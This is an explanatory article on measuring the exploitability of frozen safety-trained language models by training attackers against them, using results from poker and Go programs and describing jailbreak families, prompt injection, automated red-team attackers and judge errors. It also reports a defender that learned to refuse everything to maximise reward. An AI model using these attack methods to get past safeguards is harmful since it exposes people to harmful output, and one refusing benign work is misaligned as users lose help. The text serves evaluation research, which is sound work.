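# Measuring how exploitable a safety-trained language model is by training new attackers against it

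## What is being measured, and who plays against whom

A safety-trained language model is an AI system that writes text and has been trained to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. One way to test how well the refusals hold is to freeze the model, so that it no longer changes, and then train or search for a new attacker whose only task is to make that model fail. The attacker's success is an estimate of the model's worst-case performance. The method comes from game-playing AI, where a program's exploitability is how much it loses to an opponent built specifically to beat it.

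### What safety training does

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is usually random, the same question can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

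The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a typical training sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict the next token in a huge quantity of internet text. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of good example answers. Finally, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Variants listed in *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, include direct preference optimization, which learns from the comparisons without a separate scoring model, and Constitutional AI, which replaces human labels for harmful output with a written set of principles.

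Safety training produces a tendency to refuse. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), an early standard benchmark for attacks on language models, describes this as a mechanism by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. The model may still be able to comply, and NIST warns that attackers can target the refusal mechanism to re-enable that ability.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without using any jailbreak. The model never failed when it answered each request once, but when it answered each one 100 times, at the default randomness setting of a common software package, half of the requests drew at least one answer that a grading model counted as harmful help. One author's informal reading of the answers put the share nearer 42%. The researchers hypothesize that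 safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. Llama 2-7B is a small model from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about current flagship models. But if a model samples its answers and has some chance of failing on each one, more samples make at least one failure more likely.

Developers also add filters, separate programs that read a model's input or output and block what looks harmful. An attacker has to get past both the model and its filters, so "the defender" means the safety-trained model under test together with any filters. The defender's weights stay frozen during the test.

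### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and red teaming

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user, through the ordinary input, that is intended to get around restrictions on the model's output. NIST sorts manual methods into two families. The first exploits competing objectives by creating a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character. The second exploits a gap in coverage. The attacker writes the request in a form, such as an encoding or a rare language, that the model learned to read in pre-training but that safety training did not cover.

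A prompt injection instead exploits the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. If an assistant program reads its owner's email, a stranger can send a message that contains instructions, and the model may follow them as if the owner had written them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreak as the user working against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the intent of the user. The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people keep calling jailbreaks prompt injections. The two do overlap a little, since NIST also recognizes a "direct" prompt injection, in which the user's own text overrides instructions that an application's designer placed ahead of it. The same kind of test can measure both, although they differ in who writes the hostile text and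 what counts as a failure.

Red teaming is the general name for such testing. NIST defines it as a structured effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. People can do it by hand or automate it. *HarmBench* compared 18 methods, most of them automated, on 33 models and defenses, partly in the belief that manual testing could not cover the space of possible attacks.

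*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of red teaming. One is as an existence proof, where a single striking failure is a useful result. The other is as measurement, where the result is a rate that somebody will compare with another rate. An existence proof needs little setup, but a rate requires a definition of an attempt, a definition of success and a stated set of conditions, and most of the difficulty is in specifying these.

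### The game

An attacker plays against a defender, and a judge scores the result. A tester picks a request $x$, one harmful goal that the attacker must get the defender to fulfil. The attacker writes an input $a$, the attack, which may be the request reworded, placed in a story, translated or followed by a string of odd characters. The defender answers, and the judge reads the answer and records 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed. Since the defender's answers to the same attack can vary, an attack is naturally described by the probability $p(x,a)$ that attack $a$ succeeds on request $x$.

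In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, the judge compares the answer with the original request and is not shown the attack text, because the attack may have reworded the request so much that its intent is hard to recognize. An attack therefore doesn't count as a success if it only gets a fluent answer to a different, harmless question.

The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written grading instructions, and the choice can decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that looked for missing refusal phrases recorded success in 96.0% of 150 cases, while a language model that graded whether the answer was specific and convincing recorded 2.7%. When the researchers read the final answers that a scoring model had picked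 for one of the three target models, 31 of 50 were translations of the request back into English, which contained no refusal phrase but gave no help. A judge's strictness also varies with the attack, so choosing a stricter judge doesn't solve the problem. On a different attack, which uses nested fiction, a trained classifier recorded no successes where the grading model recorded 37.3%.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the damage. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of real failures that it wrongly records as successes. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

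$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Judge errors distort the result more when the defender is strong. If the true success rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but also counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is 5.85%. That is nearly six times the true rate, and most of the recorded successes are mistakes.

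An attacker that optimizes against the judge's verdicts may also learn to cause the judge to make mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had scored attacks with the same metric the attacks optimized, and they recommend a separate, held-out judge for the final count. Nasr and colleagues checked all of their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

### Per attempt and per request

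The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of tries on which the judge records a success. But a share of what?

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of ten requests. Defender A fails once on each of six requests, while Defender B fails six times, all on one request. Both have an ASR of 6% per attempt, since each fails on six of the hundred attempts. But if ASR is measured per request, and a request counts as lost when any attempt on it succeeds, A has an ASR of 60% and B has 10%, so an attacker who can retry would do much better against A.

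The per-request figure also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is 1% for a single attempt and about 60% for 90 attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues work out, and the attack has not become any better in between. (An attacker that learns from its failures does not fit the formula, because its $p$ changes as it goes.)

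Some published comparisons have been misleading because the attacks were given different numbers of attempts. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their method, which varies the settings under which a model generates text, against 31% for an established attack that searches with gradients. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first figure was based on 392 sampled answers per request and the second on one. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. They also ran a baseline, sending 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a very high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged a success. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model, with a somewhat different judge. The 83% also calls for some caution, since Chouldechova and colleagues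 show that many of the 160 requests are not harmful on any reasonable reading. Still, an attack that is allowed 50 tries per request should succeed more often than sending the unaltered request 50 times.

### What the attacker may see

How well an attacker does depends on what it has to work with. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- Weights and gradients (white-box). The attacker has the whole model and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would move the output. It can use them to steer its search.
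- Output probabilities (black-box with logits). The attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the model's scores for the possible next tokens. It can therefore notice that a refusal has become slightly less likely, even while the model still refuses.
- Text only (black-box, generation only). The attacker sees the finished answer and nothing else.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the first level of access. Customers of a commercial service usually have the third and sometimes part of the second. White-box results are also relevant to closed models because, as NIST notes, some attacks found on an open model also work on models the attacker can reach only through a service.

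Access is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may see, what it may change and what resources it may use. Resource limits matter as much as access. Nasr and colleagues grant their attackers a large amount of computation because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, allow a single text prompt, with no second attempt that builds on the first. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting numbers should not be compared directly.

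### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning provides terms that describe both players. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action a player could take, based on what the player currently sees. A reward is a number that grades the outcome. Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, the environment returns a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that actions with better rewards become more probable. The defender is a policy that sees a conversation and chooses tokens, and in RLHF its reward came from the model of human preferences. The attacker can also be a policy. It sees a request and writes a prompt, and its reward is the judge's verdict on the defender's answer. NIST describes this arrangement and notes that it requires only the ability to send queries to the models, with no person refining the prompts.

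### The question

Most routine testing involves no such optimization. The MLCommons benchmark applied known jailbreak techniques to 264 requests on eight open-weight models, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest, among other possible explanations, that the models failed to understand the altered prompts or had learned to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. For those three models, the unsafe-response rate under attack cannot be the worst case, because a real attacker could send the plain request instead.

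Testing a model against a fixed list of techniques measures only its resistance to those techniques. NIST says that current evaluations "may underestimate vulnerabilities accessible to actors with more time, resourcing, or luck", and the underestimate can be very large. Nasr and colleagues optimized attacks against 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them. Suppose a developer freezes the defender and gives it to someone who puts real effort into optimizing attacks against it. The two questions are how badly the defender does and how anyone would know that a better attacker would not have done far more damage.

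## Exploitability and NashConv in game-playing AI

In a game with fixed rules and a final score, the question of how badly a player can do has an exact answer. The definitions here cover two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Most of them appear in *Approximate Exploitability*, a 2022 paper by Timbers, Bard and colleagues from the AI company DeepMind and the University of Alberta.

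### Definitions

The two players' policies are $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and $u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is player 1's average score when they use these policies. Player 2's average score is $u_2=-u_1$.

Now hold player 2's policy fixed. A best response to it, $b(\pi_2)$, is any policy that scores as high as possible against it:

$$u_1(b(\pi_2),\pi_2)=\max_{\pi_1'}\,u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2).$$

A best response only has to beat one opponent, and it may be hopeless against everyone else.

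The game value is the average score that player 1 can guarantee against any opponent:

$$v_1=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

Player 2's value is $v_2=-v_1$. If both players use policies that guarantee these values, neither can gain by changing policy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

The exploitability of a single policy is the amount by which a best response to it beats the game value, which is how Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, use the term. For player 2's policy,

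$$\text{expl}(\pi_2)=u_1(b(\pi_2),\pi_2)-v_1.$$

NashConv describes a pair of policies. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\big[u_1(b(\pi_2),\pi_2)-u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)\big]+\big[u_2(\pi_1,b(\pi_1))-u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)\big].$$

The two subtracted terms cancel because the scores sum to zero. The two game values also sum to zero, so NashConv equals $\text{expl}(\pi_1)+\text{expl}(\pi_2)$. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

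The literature defines exploitability in two ways. Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, use the undivided sum, which is also called the "duality gap" in two-player zero-sum games. Two papers can therefore report exploitability figures that differ by a factor of two for the same pair of policies.

Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors can be calculated by hand. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and Alice plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. Always playing rock averages 0 and always playing scissors averages −0.25, so always playing paper is a best response. The game value is 0, so Alice's exploitability is 0.25 per round.

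If her opponent Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice averages 0 whatever she does, so she gains nothing by switching. Bob also averages 0, but he could exploit the flaw in Alice's policy and average 0.25 by always playing paper. NashConv for the pair is therefore 0.25, and the average over the two players is 0.125. If both of them played Alice's policy, NashConv would be 0.5 and the average 0.25, the same as Alice's own exploitability. This makes the average convenient when one program plays both sides, because it equals what the program loses per game, relative to optimal play, against an opponent built to beat it.

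### Local best response in poker

Rock-paper-scissors has three possible best responses to check. In a game with many moves, an exact calculation may have to go through the whole game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about $10^{14}$ decision points. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Bowling and colleagues, 2011) made it possible to compute worst-case performance in this game for the first time, using a method that often avoids a full traversal and runs well in parallel. The no-limit version, where players can bet any number of their chips, has about $10^{160}$ decision points, and Go has about $10^{170}$. For games this large, researchers must use an approximate best response, the best one that a limited search can find.

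*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced one that takes little compute, called local best response (LBR). LBR needs access to the opponent's policy so that it can look up how likely the opponent would be to fold, call or raise with any hand they might hold. It then plays ordinary poker as follows.

1. At the start of a hand, LBR treats every pair of private cards the opponent could hold as equally likely. There are 1,326 pairs in the deck, less those that its own cards rule out.
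2. After each action by the opponent, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the opponent would have acted that way with it, and rescales so that the total is 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives exact probabilities for the hidden cards.
3. On its own turn, it works out its chance $w$ of having the better hand if play continues to the end.
4. It scores each available action, with folding worth 0. Calling is worth $w\cdot\text{pot}-(1-w)\cdot c$, where $c$ is what it must pay to stay in. For a raise it also counts the chance that the opponent folds at once.
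5. It takes the action with the highest score.

Steps 3 and 4 assume that nobody will bet again after LBR's current action. This isn't always true, so LBR can play badly. But it always plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would, and its average winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability.

The bound can be loose even against a simple opponent. Suppose a program calls every bet regardless of its cards. The best response is to wait until all the cards are dealt and then bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above one half. That happens in half of the hands, and the bettor wins three quarters of them. With 200 big blinds at stake (a big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets), the profit is about $\tfrac12\times(\tfrac34-\tfrac14)\times200=50$ big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34 when it could bet in all four rounds,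 because it bet everything as soon as its chances passed one half and then lost some hands when later cards went against it. It won 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it call through the first two rounds, because the restriction kept it from betting everything that early.

Even so, LBR found large weaknesses in the best poker programs of the time. At the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs beat one another by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested two of these three, along with older entrants, and found that the programs could lose several big blinds per hand. A program that folds every hand loses only 0.75, so all the programs tested were far more exploitable than that, which a tournament among them could not have revealed.

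### Learning the best response

LBR's rule of thumb for valuing a position is specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a learned neural network. Once the opponent's policy is fixed, the opponent is part of the environment, which leaves an ordinary single-player reinforcement learning problem whose optimal policy is a best response.

Their method, ISMCTS-BR, combines this learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many continuations of the game. Each simulation starts by drawing the opponent's hidden information from its exact probabilities, as LBR does. The program then picks its own simulated moves by balancing those that have looked good against those it has rarely tried, and draws the opponent's moves from the opponent's actual policy. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates who will win from there.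 The program chooses its real move based on how often the simulations chose each option. Afterwards, the network trains on the results, learning to predict the final score and how often the search chose each move.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the approach on simple opponents for which the best possible score is known or can be estimated. Against a poker program that always calls, the attacker recovered at least 97% of that score in each of three poker games. Its lowest result was 77%, against a program that always raises in no-limit hold'em. That figure probably understates the attacker's performance, because it is measured against an upper estimate of the best possible score. Against players that choose at random, the attacker recovered 98% in Leduc poker, a toy version of the game, and 90% in limit hold'em. A harder test used policies from ten rounds of CFR+, an algorithm that gradually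 approaches a Nash equilibrium. Across seven small games, the attacker recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of NashConv.

For limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues also ran LBR, which allows a direct comparison. The figures are NashConv in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Policy under test | Exact | Learned attacker | LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
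| Random | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

Always folding appears as 1,500 here and 0.75 big blinds above because NashConv sums over both seats. LBR does slightly better against "always call", which plays exactly as LBR assumes, and much worse against random play.

LBR sometimes found more exploitability than the learned attacker. Timbers and colleagues tested the learned attacker on a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program, and it won 1.259 big blinds per hand. Against the original Slumbot, LBR won 0.522 when it could only fold or call, and 0.763 when it could choose among 56 bets in every round. It won about 4 when it had to call through the first two rounds and could bet only after that. With this small amount of poker-specific tuning, LBR found roughly three times as much exploitability as the more general learned attacker.

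### Go and the learning signal

Timbers and colleagues also tested Go, where nobody can compute exact exploitability. They trained two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns by playing against itself, which differed in how they learned to judge positions. The first version won only 23.25% of its direct games against the second. But the learned attacker won about 20% of its games against the first and about 40% against the second, so the weaker player seemed harder to exploit, which the direct results alone would not have shown.

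The 20% and 40% figures measure how far one training procedure got in a fixed time, not how exploitable the program is. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the attacker plays both colours equally often, then an attacker with win rate $w$ averages $2w-1$, which is a lower bound on the program's averaged exploitability. At 40% the bound is −0.2. Exploitability can't be negative, so we learn nothing about the worst case from this result. A copy of the program would have done better, since it would win half its games against the original.

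Timbers and colleagues got much better results by first training the attacker against an AlphaZero that ran one simulation per move, which is much easier to beat, and then raising the number in steps to 800. This schedule, from easy opponents to hard ones, is called a curriculum. It gives the attacker early wins. Without them, every move earns the same reward and the attacker has little to learn from. The win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published graph more cautiously, as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations. On either reading, the bound is now well above zero.

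Each experiment took a lot of computing power, with roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips playing the games and 4 more training the network.

### How hard the exploit is to find

Exploitability alone does not distinguish an obvious weakness from an obscure one. A chess player who always resigns loses every game to a best response, and so does a very strong player with one subtle flaw that a perfect opponent could exploit every time. The two are equally exploitable, even though anyone can beat the first and perhaps nobody alive can beat the second.

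Tracking how an attacker learns over time provides information that its final score does not. For example, Timbers and colleagues tested two policies in Leduc poker with nearly equal exact exploitability: always folding, at 1, and a policy from seven rounds of CFR+, at 1.01. The attacker took longer to learn to exploit the CFR+ policy.

Later work on Go treats this difficulty as a measure of robustness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes training-compute robustness, which is high when training a winning attacker takes a lot of computation. It also describes inference-compute robustness, the ability of a program to overcome its weaknesses by using more computation during play, and human robustness, which means that nobody can lure the program into game-losing blunders that a human would not make.

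Measuring an attacker's compute also helps distinguish an exploit from superior strength. Training a copy of a Go program for longer could produce a player that beats the original, but Wang and colleagues did not want to count that as an attack. They therefore tracked how much compute the attacker used in training and play, and looked for an attacker that beats the program but loses to players the program beats easily.

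However, how hard a program is to exploit depends on the attack method. The AlphaZero programs became much easier to exploit once the attacker trained with a curriculum, although the programs had not changed.

### Attacking a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, which in idealized forms converges to a Nash equilibrium, so one might expect it to be hard to exploit. Its strength also depends on how many positions it examines before each move, measured in visits. With 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

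The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started from random weights and trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The curriculum began with earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to later ones. In the second attack, it then increased the amount of search.

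The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It had trained for 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), or 0.13% of KataGo's training. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

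They then repeated the procedure against the patched program and found a completely different attack. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. This "cyclic" attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when it used 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but even at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program. Training the attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

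Both attackers lose to human amateurs, but the weakness they found is quite general. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the cyclic attack from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Players had used KataGo as a partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before.

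### New attackers against hardened programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues found that the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 playing with 32 visits. They then trained the attacker against the hardened versions for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring of stones, executed slightly differently.

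In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on cyclic positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which a program learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the program again. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer instead of the convolutional networks that earlier programs shared, in case those networks caused the flaw. Newly trained attackers beat all three. The table combines some of these results with those of Wang and colleagues; the last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the target's.

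| Attacker | Target | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing trick | KataGo, 2022 | No search | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| Cyclic | KataGo, 2022, with passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% | 14% |
| "Gift" | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Last attacker of the nine rounds | Program after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Separately trained cyclic | Program after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |

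The "gift" attacker, which induces KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, was a new kind of exploit. Training KataGo on cyclic positions had neither prevented it nor removed the cyclic weakness. Another cyclic attacker won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The transformer program lost 78% of its games at the same search level to an attacker trained against it, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause of the weakness.

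With a moderate amount of search, the nine-round program beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against, usually more than 95% of the time. The separately trained attacker in the table started from an early checkpoint of the original cyclic attacker and had no access to the program's intermediate versions. After 500 GPU-days it was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits. This was faster progress than the original attacker had made against the undefended KataGo, so by that measure nine rounds of hardening had not made the program harder to exploit.

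The same attacker did poorly at higher search levels. At 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo 97% of the time, it stalled at a 4% win rate. A tester with only this attacker might have concluded that the program was safe as long as it searched deeply enough. But the last attacker from the nine rounds, which had several times the training compute, won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

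## Defining exploitability for a frozen language model

A definition of exploitability for a language model has to state what an attacker may do and how much a successful attack counts, because no existing rules settle these as they do in Go.

### The definition

The defender $d$ takes the place of the Go program. A request $x$ comes from a stated collection, such as a benchmark's list of harmful requests. The attacker is a policy $\pi$ that reads $x$ and chooses an attack $a$, possibly at random. In place of a final score there is $p_d(x,a)$, the probability that defender $d$ fails on request $x$ under attack $a$. The attacker's expected score is therefore

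$$F(\pi,d)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p_d(x,a)\big],$$

which averages first over the attacks that the attacker might choose for a request and then over the requests. If the threat model allows several attempts, $a$ stands for the whole series, and $p_d(x,a)$ is the chance that at least one of them succeeds.

Let $\Pi_B$ be the class of attackers that the threat model allows, limited to those that stay within a budget $B$. The exploitability of the defender relative to that class and budget is

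$$\text{expl}_{\Pi,B}(d)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_B}F(\pi,d)-v,\qquad v=\min_{d'}\max_{\pi\in\Pi_B}F(\pi,d').$$

The game value $v$ is the failure rate that even the best possible defender would have against the worst attacker in the class.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a class. GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. It may change one tool response, or a set of unprotected files, that the defender will read during its task. It usually sees the user's latest message and can try attacks on the defender a limited number of times, often getting back token probabilities as well as the answer. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these rules. In training, only the final attack counts towards the score, so failed practice attacks use up tries but carry no other penalty.

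Widening the class or raising the budget cannot lower the maximum, because every earlier attacker is still available. But nobody can calculate the maximum by trying every option, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Any actual test therefore uses an approximate best response, whose success rate is a lower bound on the maximum, apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge.

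### Why the game value is zero

If only harmful answers count as failures, the value $v$ is 0, because a defender that refuses everything never fails. A defender's exploitability is then the highest attack success rate that any allowed attacker can achieve against it.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use the same fact to prove a theorem about their training method, Self-RedTeam. In this method, one language model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles. The underlying game is zero-sum. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, with a plain refusal worth exactly 0, and the attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. The theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof is by contradiction:

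1. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, but some prompt gets an unsafe answer.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender is already averaging −1.
3. By refusing everything instead, the defender would average 0. It can gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

The proof treats the defender's answer to a prompt as fixed, whereas a language model usually draws its answers at random. Suppose a prompt gets a useful, safe answer worth 0.5 nine times in ten and an unsafe answer worth −1 otherwise. The average is $0.9\times0.5-0.1=0.35$, which is better for the defender than refusing. If the attacker has another prompt on which the defender can score at most 0, it has no reason to send this one, and the defender loses nothing by leaving the flaw. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) note in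 *MAGIC* that the equilibrium in Self-RedTeam guarantees safety only on average. They use a stricter kind, a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe fallback, every answer the defender has any chance of giving is then safe. With harm-only scoring the problem doesn't arise, because the average score on a prompt is $-p_d(x,a)$, which is zero only if the defender never fails.

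Liu and colleagues state explicitly that neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium. After Self-RedTeam training, their 14-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the adversarial prompts in one static attack set, down from 74.2%. Since the game value is zero, 37.2% is a lower bound on the model's exploitability on the requests in that set. In Go, an attacker's 37.2% win rate would not show that its opponent is exploitable, because evenly matched players each win half their games.

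The argument assumes that refusal is harmless. If the attacker's goal is to stop an assistant from doing its job, a refusal achieves that goal, and the game value may be above zero.

### The best attack on each request

A best response to a frozen defender has a simple form if the attacker may use any attack on any request:

$$\max_{\pi}F(\pi,d)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a}\,p_d(x,a)\Big].$$

For example, if three attacks on the same request succeed with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, an attacker that picks among them uniformly at random succeeds 33% of the time, while one that always uses the third succeeds 60% of the time. Mixing attacks can't beat always using the best one, because the mixture's success rate is a weighted average of the individual rates. And since the defender does not change between requests, the attacker can choose the best attack for each request separately. In *Safety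 Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) likewise observe that the attacker's problem in their training game splits up by request.

So the attacker doesn't need to randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, randomizing protects a player from an opponent who adapts, but a frozen defender can't adapt. The simplification fails if a filter keeps a history and locks out users after several suspicious messages, because an attack on one request then affects the next. It also fails if the attacker must split a limited search budget among the requests, or if the tester requires one attack that works on all of them.

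In practice, researchers often train attackers to randomize. Paulus and colleagues subtract a penalty from the attacker's reward when its choices drift too far from those of an ordinary language model. The penalty keeps the attacks in readable language, which makes searching easier but limits the test to natural-language attacks. It also spreads the attacker's choices over many prompts of varying quality, so the attacker's average success rate is lower than its best prompt's success rate. The best prompt's rate is the one that approximates the maximum.

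The difference between an average and a maximum can reverse a comparison between defenders. Suppose there is one request and 1,000 possible prompts for it. Defender A fails 0.1% of the time on 999 of the prompts and 95% of the time on the last one. Defender B fails 5% of the time on all of them. A's average failure rate is

$$\frac{999\times0.001+0.95}{1000}\approx0.2\%.$$

B's average failure rate is 5%, so B looks about 25 times worse than A by that measure. But an attacker that knows A's one bad prompt succeeds against A 95% of the time and can succeed against B at most 5% of the time.

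Exploitability also depends on the attacker's budget. An attacker that doesn't know the bad prompt but can try 59 different prompts, chosen at random, has only a 5.9% chance of including the bad one.

| Attacker | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | 0.2% | 5% |
| 59 different random prompts | 11% | 95% |
| The best prompt, sent once | 95% | 5% |

Defender A is safer against both random attackers but far less safe against the informed one. A claim that one defender is "less exploitable" than the other is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class of attackers and the budget.

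### The defender that refuses everything

Under harm-only scoring, a program that answers every message with a refusal has an exploitability of zero. It is also useless.

NashConv includes a second term for what the defender could gain by switching, but with harm-only scoring this term adds no information. The best response to any attacker is to refuse everything, so the defender's possible gain is simply its current failure rate. NashConv is then

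$$\big[\max_{\pi'}F(\pi',d)-F(\pi,d)\big]+\big[F(\pi,d)-0\big]=\max_{\pi'}F(\pi',d),$$

which is the attacker's best success rate again.

The defender's half of NashConv becomes informative once helpful answers add to the defender's score. Suppose half of all messages are benign, and the defender scores 1 for answering one of them helpfully and 0 for refusing it. An attacker still gains nothing against the program that always refuses, so the attacker's half is zero. But the program could average 0.5 per message instead of 0 by answering the benign messages and refusing the rest, so its NashConv is 0.5, all from the defender's half.

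Training can push a real model in this direction. In *Red Teaming Game*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained attackers and defenders against each other, using a model that scored the toxicity of the answers. The defender consistently earned higher rewards by opening with a stock phrase about being an AI language model and then refusing. When the researchers tried to filter out answers containing typical refusal words, the defender learned many other ways to refuse.

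Liu and colleagues avoid this by giving the attacker benign requests as well as harmful ones. The attacker rewrites a benign request so that it looks suspicious, and wins points if the defender refuses it. The defender's training reward has one part for harm, worth $h$, and one for refusal, worth $r$:

| Prompt and answer | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, refusal | $+h$ | $+r$ | $h+r$ |
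| Harmful prompt, harmless answer without a refusal | $+h$ | $-r$ | $h-r$ |
| Harmful prompt, harmful answer | $-h$ | $-r$ | $-h-r$ |
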